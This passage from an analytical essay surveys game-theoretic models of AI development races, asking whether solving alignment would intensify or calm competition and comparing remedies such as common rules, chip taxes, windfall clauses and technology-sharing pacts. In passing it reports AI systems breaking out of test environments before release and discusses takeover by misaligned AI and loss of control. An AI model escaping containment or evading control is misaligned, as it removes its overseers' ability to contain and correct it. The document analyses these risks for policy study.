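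Faster safety research doesn't always remove the possibility of a race. When the hazard grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close the speed of safety research, *g*, comes to the maximum speed of development. Firms that care more about the distant future are more inclined to pace, because the worst hazards of such a race come late.

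If a method removed the hazard at every level of capability, firms would race, but no misaligned system would cause a disaster. So losing the restraint of fear is dangerous mainly while alignment is only partly solved. The model also treats *g* as fixed, but Anthropic moved engineers to safety work during its 2026 pause. If pausing speeds up safety research, firms have another reason to pause.

### Progress that rivals can't see

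The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only at deployment, after a fixed delay. A firm can then agree to pace but race in secret, building a lead that it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

The delay doesn't matter when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, since firms won't pace anyway, and it doesn't prevent pacing when the hazard is very high. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and the longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the hazard. With the invented numbers above, the limit is about three years at a hazard of 0.15 but only about six months at 0.11.

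Firms with moderate fears are therefore the most vulnerable to suspicion. If alignment progress reduced the hazard from 0.15 to 0.11, pacing would still be possible in principle, but only between firms that reveal their work much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator follow its research.

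The model assumes that an internal AI system can't cause harm until its developer deploys it, so delay also postpones the danger. That assumption is too optimistic for some dangers, because in 2026 OpenAI systems broke out of test environments before their release.

### When fear cancels out

In Tan's model, two competitors are close to having artificial general intelligence, and one of them must decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs *I*. The system is aligned with probability π. If it is aligned, the first to deploy wins a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is not, a disaster follows and each of them loses *D*. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

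Suppose V is 20, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. A competitor that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. If it lets its rival deploy first, its expected payoff is −20, so deploying first is better by 6. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −194 and −200, and the difference would still be 6, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way.

With these numbers, a competitor prefers to deploy before its rival once the prize exceeds 12.5. A firm with no rival would deploy only if the prize exceeded 37.5, because only then would it expect to gain. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper value rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore only widens the range of prizes for which competitors deploy despite expecting to end up worse off.

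Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country survives if neither side strikes first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race he describes, waiting doesn't keep a country safe, because its rival deploys and everyone is exposed to whatever it built. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which sets out his argument for general readers, describes Washington and Beijing as both knowing that the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first.

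Fear of misalignment can even speed up deployment when each competitor thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a firm believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 50, the firm would deploy first for any prize above 6.25, instead of 12.5. If the loss would be 100, it would deploy even if the prize were zero, to stop the rival from deploying first. Solving alignment would not remove this motive if a firm suspected that its rival would skip an alignment method that lowers performance.

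For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It might convince everyone that a larger one would be terrible, but that fear cancels out, and competitors who trust themselves more than their rivals would speed up. The 2026 pauses followed much smaller accidents, but they count against his conclusion only to the extent that the companies were worried about a wider disaster. The accidents also threatened the responsible company's own business, and losses that fall on one company don't cancel out.

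### What the two answers depend on

The models are more similar than they seem, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model too, fear doesn't affect a firm's decision to race if it is level with its rival and certain the rival will race. Slowing down would then leave the frontier, and therefore the hazard, unchanged, while the firm fell behind. Fear restrains firms only because each can expect the other to respond to its actions or to have its own fear of disaster.

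Because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, he leaves out the possibility that neither competitor deploys. If both held back indefinitely, they would get roughly 0. Adding that option to the first set of numbers, and letting chance decide who is first if both try to deploy, gives these payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −14 |
| **Firm deploys** | −14, −20 | −17, −17 |

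This is another stag hunt. If the loss from a disaster were 20 instead of 100, each firm would do better by deploying whatever its rival did, so both would deploy. A loss above 30 makes mutual restraint possible, but it doesn't ensure that either firm will trust the other to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that would each prefer to stop at once if the other did. Stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust between them is low, both race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually. At intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Seeing a rival's decisions sooner doesn't always help, because at intermediate trust a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait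 for it, and if both wait, neither stops.

The models also differ in what second place is worth. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind keeps earning money and can catch up, while in Tan's main case it gets nothing. With his formulas and the numbers above, the suicide region disappears if the second firm can expect 40% of the prize. AI companies a few months behind the leader now sell products to millions of people, which looks more like the first model. The heads of those companies may still believe that the final prize will go to one winner.

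Fear can also restrain only one side. In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause. In some conditions, the state that is ahead pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding a growing existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

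In Roussel and colleagues' model, solving alignment would weaken the case for pausing. If it cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 15% to 3%, the catastrophe would have to be five times as bad to produce the same expected loss.

### Unreliable AI as a brake

Outside game theory, a commenter on the essay *AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes) also argues that AI's faults slow it down, calling the difficulties of AI development, including misalignment, "an important brake and our lease on life". The commenter expects things to go badly once AI stops making mistakes, and worries about government surveillance, highly persuasive advertising, and laboratories that respond to a new alignment technique by racing harder at the same level of risk.

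The reply in defence of the essay is that laboratories don't justify racing by pointing to alignment research. They race for money, with some appeal to national security and a vague bias towards building things, not because anyone has guaranteed that the technology will help humanity. Removing the fear of misalignment would therefore change little, though it might make public support for a pause slightly harder to win.

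The reply fits the behavior of company heads, several of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and raced anyway. It also fits the online experiment, where participants made at most slightly more unsafe choices when the risk was much lower. But the companies held back some models in 2026, so fear had some effect, at least fear of misuse and of accidents they had already seen.

Even if the reply is right that feeling safe leads nobody to race, more reliable AI could still speed up the race. If customers can trust a system with more of their work, each step in capability brings in more money, which means a higher α in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose better reliability raises α from 0.4 to 0.6 in the earlier example and changes nothing else. The cutoffs then rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.3, and a hazard of 0.15 is no longer enough to sustain pacing.

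Public fear may hold competitors back more than the reply suggests, because some demands for restraint depend explicitly on alignment being unsolved. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues report the institute's finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Reliable alignment methods would do much to meet that condition, even if companies had not yet agreed to accept the loss of performance from using them.

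## Would solved alignment raise the stakes of winning?

Solving alignment would remove one reason to hold back, but it could also make winning worth more. A general who can't trust an AI to obey him won't let it command an army, however capable it is. If he knew it would follow his orders, he could give it control of the army, the spies and the weapons laboratories. He would then gain more from getting such an AI first, and a rival government would have more to fear.

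This argument is strongest between states. Courts and police still protect the owners of a company that loses the race, even if it loses its customers, but a state that loses to a rival with overwhelming military power has no higher authority to appeal to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is unsolved and one state builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. The state has a 40% chance of dominating its rival and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys both. In the remaining 40% of cases, the AI is too unreliable to use for anything important. Reliable alignment removes the risk of disaster and doubles the state's chance of dominating to 80%. If the rival considers domination as bad as disaster, its danger grows only from 60% to 80%, because it was already at risk from an accident. Solved alignment therefore increases the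 appeal of winning more than the threat of a rival's victory, which grows only if an unreliable AI might have been useless instead of catastrophic.

### When higher stakes cancel cheaper safety

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how higher stakes could affect precautions. In the extended version, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(*cen*), where *c* is the score it loses per unit of safety, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. With four teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a better method halves *c*, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. But if enmity also doubles, to 1, safety falls back to 0.5 and the risk returns to 50%.

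The team described earlier, with an enmity of 0.5, valued its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and disaster at −10. If a reliable AI lets the rival dominate everyone else, the team may value the rival's success at −10, which doubles its enmity to 20/20, or 1. If instead the team's own success becomes worth 30 and nothing else changes, enmity rises only to 0.75.

The table gives the risk of disaster for other combinations.

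| Enmity | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Higher stakes can cancel a moderate improvement in safety methods, but not a very large one. At c = 0.25, every team is safe at any enmity up to 1, the highest level the model allows, though some real rivals may exceed it.

Enmity in this model is already defined for the case where the rival's AI works as intended. Solved alignment therefore raises enmity only if a reliable AI gives its owner more power than one that merely avoids disaster.

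### What remains of the case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if these premises hold, the race is self-defeating. Their title refers to a 2024 proposal, from a commission that advises the US Congress, for a programme like the Manhattan Project.

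Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win. A rival might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of its AI, and the few people who controlled the AI might take power at home. Solved alignment removes only the loss of control, and it may make a coup easier. They want a superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. An AI aligned with its owner has no such limit unless the owner builds one in.

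One of their examples shows how much the case for restraint depends on the risk of losing control. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination, which a state concerned with survival considers equally bad. The United States therefore goes ahead. If alignment is solved, its own 10% risk disappears, but the 20% remains because domination is as bad as before. Previously the United States would have held back if it had put China's chance below 10%. Now any chance is a reason to race, unless war or a coup is likely enough to outweigh it. Those two dangers would have to add more than 20 percentage points of risk to justify restraint, up from 10 before.

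Katzke and Futerman model the race as a stag hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. If solved alignment raised the value of racing alone to 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it raised the value to 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the race is a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less to a state than both holding back.

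In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
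| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision reflects five risks: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do what people want. They say alignment removes only the first. But the revision also depends on the claim that a race leaves too little time for alignment research, and solving alignment would remove that problem.

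The second revision also depends partly on misalignment. In an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, a small lead could grow into domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer mainly that the leader might lose control of the systems meant to give it power, but this answer would be much weaker if alignment were solved.

They warn that the order of the payoffs matters, not the numbers, but the numbers can still illustrate the effect of solving alignment. If solving alignment fully reversed the first two revisions, racing alone would be worth 4 and racing together 2. Mutual restraint, at 5, would still be best, but a state would need to be more than 67% confident in its rival's restraint to hold back itself, up from 33%. The case for restraint would also depend much more on the benefits of cooperation. Without them, mutual restraint would be worth 3, and the game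 would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Assuming a full reversal overstates the change, since four of the five risks would remain.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* has the same authors as the earlier *Against racing to AGI*, plus Matthew Rendall, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view. The dangers listed in the later paper are being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control. Rendall and his co-authors call the first two familiar from past arms races, so solving alignment would turn the AI race back into something more like an ordinary arms race. They also warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done. A state might believe that alignment is solved at one level of capability and then build something its methods can't control.

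### The threat of a preventive attack

Nuclear-armed states deter each other because each could still retaliate after being attacked. A superintelligence might remove that ability by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by helping to build a defence no missile could get through. Katzke and Futerman think a rival who expected this might attack data centres and chip factories before the superintelligence was finished. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited.

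They consider how a state might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they would not be racing. It might hide the project, but that is hard with a project this large. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Solving alignment weakens this last objection. If safety takes little extra time, two evenly matched states could each hope to win without neglecting it, and neither would need to attack, but only until one of them pulled ahead.

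Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might fail. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk one in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries are already in dispute over it.

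Solved alignment would weaken some of these doubts. Leaders who had seen an AI reliably carry out difficult orders would find it harder to dismiss the threat as science fiction or to regard a rival's project as harmless. But they would have one less reason to attack, because a state that feared only an accident would no longer need to destroy its rival's data centres.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but might also lead to war. If AI projects became secure against hackers, states could only sabotage them with missiles, and one might attack a data centre because of a mistaken report. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers do without huge data centres, which are the easiest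 targets. If alignment were already solved, the extra time would be less valuable because researchers would not need it to find a method, but governments could still use it to agree on how to limit the winner's power.

### Racing to keep AI from the wrong owner

People who worry more about misuse than accidents have a reason to race if they think they are more trustworthy than their rivals. Whoever controls the most powerful AI may control everyone else, so a responsible developer would want to build it first. It might also want to build AI that can defend against biological weapons and cyberattacks before weaker systems make such attacks easy. Since jailbreaks are hard to prevent, it could race to develop AI internally and release as little as possible.

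Fear of accidents, by contrast, discourages hurrying, because haste leaves less time to test a system or understand its behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it would misuse a powerful AI and a 25% chance that its rival would. Each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of an accident is 10%. If the developer hurries, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance of an accident rises to 16%. If there is no accident, hurrying reduces the chance of misuse from 15% to 11%. But it raises the total chance of a catastrophe from 23.5% to about 25%, so the developer does not hurry.

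If reliable alignment removes the accidents, hurrying cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 11%, so even a developer that is neither greedy nor reckless has a good reason to race. Its rival may believe the same about itself. If both hurry, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of misuse returns to 15%.

### Hostile states that are falling behind

A losing state might deploy a technology before it understands the risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model which states would take this gamble. Two states advance at random times through three levels of knowledge about a technology, and deployment is risk-free only at the top level. Below that, a state can gamble on its most powerful version, use a weaker and safer one if it has one, or wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

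In a simplified version, suppose the laggard will certainly lose unless it deploys what it has now, which gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster. Winning saves it a loss of *e*, its enmity, and a disaster adds a further loss of 1 − *e*. It deploys if 0.3*e* is greater than 0.1(1 − *e*), which is true when *e* is above 0.25. The next table gives the threshold for weaker laggards and for a safer technology.

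| Laggard's chance of winning now | Threshold, 10% risk of disaster | Threshold, 1% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The table shows that a strong laggard gambles even if it is only mildly hostile, while a weak one gambles only if it is very hostile. In the full model, the laggard might also catch up if it waits, or the leader might cause a disaster first.

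A close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. Level runners have a fair chance of winning honestly, and one far behind gives up, but one slightly closer to the leader might win by cutting a corner. A laggard that catches up can get the same performance with less risk by deploying a version it understands better. So if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk of disaster falls when it catches up. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the risk rises. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

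A safer technology makes the gamble attractive to many more states, as the last column of the table shows. If solved alignment removed all risk of disaster, this wider appeal would only make states deploy sooner. But the disasters in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also include unintended nuclear war and the theft of dangerous weapons, which alignment doesn't prevent. A state might therefore deploy an obedient military AI that still carries a serious risk of starting a war by misreading a rival's intentions.

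In the model, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it the same, while every other factor can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues note that if the United States were developing a new weapon, the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

### The case for calm

Solving alignment could instead calm the race. A misaligned superintelligence threatens the winner, the loser and people who never took part. Without that danger, the same haste would do far less harm. In the example of the two developers, if the chance of an accident is 16% when both hurry, the total chance of catastrophe is about 29%. With reliable alignment, it is 15% however fast they go.

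Solved alignment would also remove some reasons to hurry. If everyone used the method, developers would not have to fear a careless rival. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead partly so that it could use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe. If safety took little time, this argument for a large lead would be much weaker.

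A leader with a safe system could also share more with a rival, including medical advances, economic growth and the use of its AI, without worrying that the AI would get out of control. If a share of the benefits made the rival's success worth 8 to a team instead of 0, enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and all four teams in the earlier example would be fully safe even at c = 1.

*The IAEA Solution*, a GovAI paper, describes how sharing technology can restrain a race without outside enforcement. A laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs. Reliable alignment could make more AI technology safe enough to share under such a deal.

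Rendall and his co-authors describe other ways advanced AI could promote peace. Fast growth might make countries richer and less inclined to fight over scarce resources. AI could help monitor arms agreements and reduce the misunderstandings that lead to war. Enemies have also cooperated on safety before. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident. But this cooperation didn't end the arms race.

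The strongest reason for calm is that some countries already live comfortably beside a much stronger one. A state that trusts the leader to respect its independence doesn't need to win and can let the leader go first. Solved alignment would assure it that the leader's AI will do what the leader intends.

### What decides between the two cases

Much depends on how far a small lead raises the chance of winning and on what that lead is worth after the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability advancing through numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but not a rival at level 29. If only a large lead allows domination, a state that is slightly behind can still defend itself, so neither the fear of losing nor the case for a preventive attack is strong. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear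 deterrents even against superintelligence. Military power may also depend on making huge numbers of drones and other weapons, which takes factories as well as software.

A lead is also hard to keep if rivals can steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies can't yet protect their models against theft by the most capable states. But AI might improve the defences, and an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. None of this has been tested, so governments will probably act on guesses. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might each believe they are ahead.

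Hostility also matters, and the evidence about the United States and China is mixed. Rendall and his co-authors find no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations connected with the United States. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed its survival depended on winning. But President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration says it wants global dominance in the technology. Public evidence can't rule out a secret project in either country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so.

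The case for calm also requires rivals to believe that the winner will share. Solved alignment doesn't guarantee that it will, because an AI that always obeys its owner will also obey an order to break a promise. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but the owner would have to give up the power to change the AI's instructions unilaterally. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival.

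A rival also has to consider who will control the AI later, because the present government's promises would mean little if a small group could use the AI to take over the winning country. Public talk of dominance makes such promises harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" as something that would give China and Russia reason to worry. A leader that shares useful systems while the race is still close gives its rivals a benefit before they have to trust it. A promise to share after victory is harder to believe, because nobody may be able to enforce it by then.

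## What would let competitors pay for safety?

Solving alignment would reduce how much performance competitors sacrifice for safety, but they would still be tempted to skimp on safety while winning is worth a lot. Remedies change what each competitor gains by hurrying. They bind everyone to the same limit, change the price of computing power, share the winner's gains, or reward a rival for leaving the race.

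### What a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares racing labs to labs that follow a common rule. Its three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a span Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Safety knowledge accumulates every month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

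The common rule in the table is the research share that maximises the three labs' joint payoff. The 37 months in the last row come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
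| Labs race, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |

Progress continues even with a research share of 0.06% because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so they have about 2,900 times as much after 69 months. Companies buy much of their computing power to compete, so a real rule might slow that growth too.

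The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He also tries 25%, the chance that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. With that figure, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### Why racing labs go so fast

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the takeoff period, which comes to 1.39 for a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025 of cumulative hazard, enough to make up for the 3% a year at which labs discount future profits. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it removes

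Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the common rule does.

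The first term comes from the shared hazard. A lab counts only its own third of the harm, so a month of delay must prevent three times as much harm to seem worthwhile as it would if the lab counted all of it. The second term comes from competition for the prize. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning, so each month of delay lowers the lab's chance. Under a common rule, all the labs slow equally, their chances stay the same, and the second term disappears.

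How much each force matters depends on which one Gan removes first. If speed no longer affected who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If each lab instead counted all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, leaving the contest to explain only 39% of the improvement. The forces multiply each other, because a third as much temptation is enough to make a lab hurry if it counts only a third of the harm. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the improvement to the contest, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

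Gan chose the value of κ, which sets how much speed helps a lab win, to make racing labs spend 50% on capability research. He didn't measure it, so any of that spending the other forces can't explain is counted as an effect of competition. Labs might also race because they think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because labs would spend more than half on research even if speed didn't help them win. Gan notes that AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10% in surveys, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If lab heads hold similar views, evidence about the danger might slow them as much as a smaller prize would.

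### One careful lab, or no secrets

Suppose one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% by itself. Its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the careful lab's restraint and 4 from its rivals' response. The careful lab arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1% by Gan's formulas.

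Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway. Gan's result is therefore less encouraging than the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm shows convincing restraint.

Gan finds one other way to reach the common rule's pace, which is for every lab to immediately publish all its capability findings. The labs would all work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead. Each would supply only a third of the research that advances the frontier, so its gain from speeding up would shrink in the same proportion as its share of the hazard. Each lab would then choose the common rule's slow pace on its own.

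This requires complete and immediate publication. A lab that delays publishing its findings has a head start until it does, and any research a lab keeps private gives labs a reason to hurry again. Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer because he had such partial openness in mind. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. If alignment is solved, published findings could also help people who want a capable, obedient system for harmful purposes.

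### Fines, subsidies and the price of computing power

A government could fine companies that skip the safety method. In the first game between Oak and Pine, a company gains 2 by skipping the method if its rival uses it and 3 if its rival also skips it, so a fine of more than 3 makes using the method the better choice whatever the rival does. A subsidy of more than 3 for using the method has the same effect, but the government must pay it to both companies, while a fine that works never has to be paid. However, a government can subsidize a foreign company that it has no power to fine. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues which found that either policy can reduce risk, but that only taxes can lead to overregulation and lost innovation.

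Fines and subsidies of this kind work only if the government can tell who used the method. If it can't, it may still be able to influence the price of computing power, which companies need for both safety and performance. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a competitor that spends an amount *X* of computing power on performance gets p = BX^β, where *B* and β are constants. If it spends *Y* on safety, its odds of not causing a disaster are

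s = AY^α / p^θ,

where *A* and α are also constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

Suppose α = β = 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If computing power becomes so cheap that competitors buy four times as much and divide it in the same proportions, that chance falls to 74% when θ is 1.5 and rises to 85% when θ is 0.5. In general, with identical competitors, more expensive computing power makes AI safer only if θ is above α/β, which is 1 in this example.

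A tax on chips could therefore improve safety while alignment is hard but reduce it once alignment is easy. A method whose performance penalty hardly grows as systems become more capable would give a low θ. If chips then became more expensive, companies would lose more safety than they gained by building weaker systems. Governments would need a rough estimate of θ before choosing a tax, but most measurements so far of how much safety methods reduce performance come from refusal training.

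Jensen and colleagues also model a government that subsidises one competitor. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as the government likes, because the subsidised company gets so far ahead that it can spend most of its computing power on safety. But a small subsidy can make AI less safe, for the same reason that cheaper computing power can.

Choosing whom to subsidise is also hard. When safety reduces performance, helping the weaker company catch up makes the race closer and more dangerous, so the subsidy should go to the stronger one. Subsidising a company usually helps if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only slightly more cautious. Caution here means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and a company that wants a subsidy has an incentive to claim that belief. The result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize, and a company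 that profits from every gain in performance might not use its lead to improve safety. A government that subsidises one company until its rivals cannot catch up concentrates power, which would be more dangerous if alignment were solved.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away much of any extraordinary profit it makes from AI. Bova and colleagues showed that in the 2013 race model, such a promise acts like lower enmity between the competitors.

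The four teams described earlier value their own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and disaster at −10, and face a 50% chance of disaster. If the winner must give 30% of its gains to the three losers, a team's own success is worth 7 and a rival's is worth 1, so enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the chance of disaster falls to 29%. Each team's expected payoff rises from −3.75 to about −1.15. If the 30% goes instead to charities that no team cares about, the chance of disaster still falls to 39%, and each team's expected payoff is still higher than if the winner kept everything.

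Companies therefore have a reason to sign if the others do. Bova and colleagues likewise found that firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the race is more dangerous.

The benefit depends on how the company values a disaster. If it counts only its own profits, it values disaster at 0, the same as losing the race. Giving 30% to charity then reduces what it would lose in a disaster as much as what it would gain by winning, so its safety doesn't change. Giving the money to rivals instead lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, from 75% to 71%.

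A promise to a rival can help even if only one side makes it, because the leader's safety depends on the second team's enmity when all capabilities are public. If a leader ahead by 0.2 convincingly promises its rival 30% of the gains, the rival's enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.57. The main objection is that the leader might be powerful enough to break the promise by the time it has to keep it.

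### Paying a rival to leave the race

*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with the laggard before the race is over, in return for the laggard's restraint. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, its main result is that the leader has a reason to offer this pact if the two are not too close in capability.

A laggard is more likely to accept a deal to drop out when it is far behind. Suppose two states race for a prize worth 10, with a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 10. If one drops out, the other can take its time and avoid the disaster. The leader offers to share other discoveries, worth 2 to the laggard, if the laggard drops out. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from racing, so it does better by accepting. The leader also gains, since it expects 6.2 from racing and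 would get 8 from the pact even if it lost as much from sharing as the laggard gained. But a laggard with a 40% chance of winning expects 2.6 from racing, so it refuses.

The laggard might also take the discoveries and use them to rejoin the race. The leader can guard against this by sharing a little at a time and inspecting the laggard's laboratories. Similar safeguards haven't always worked for nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

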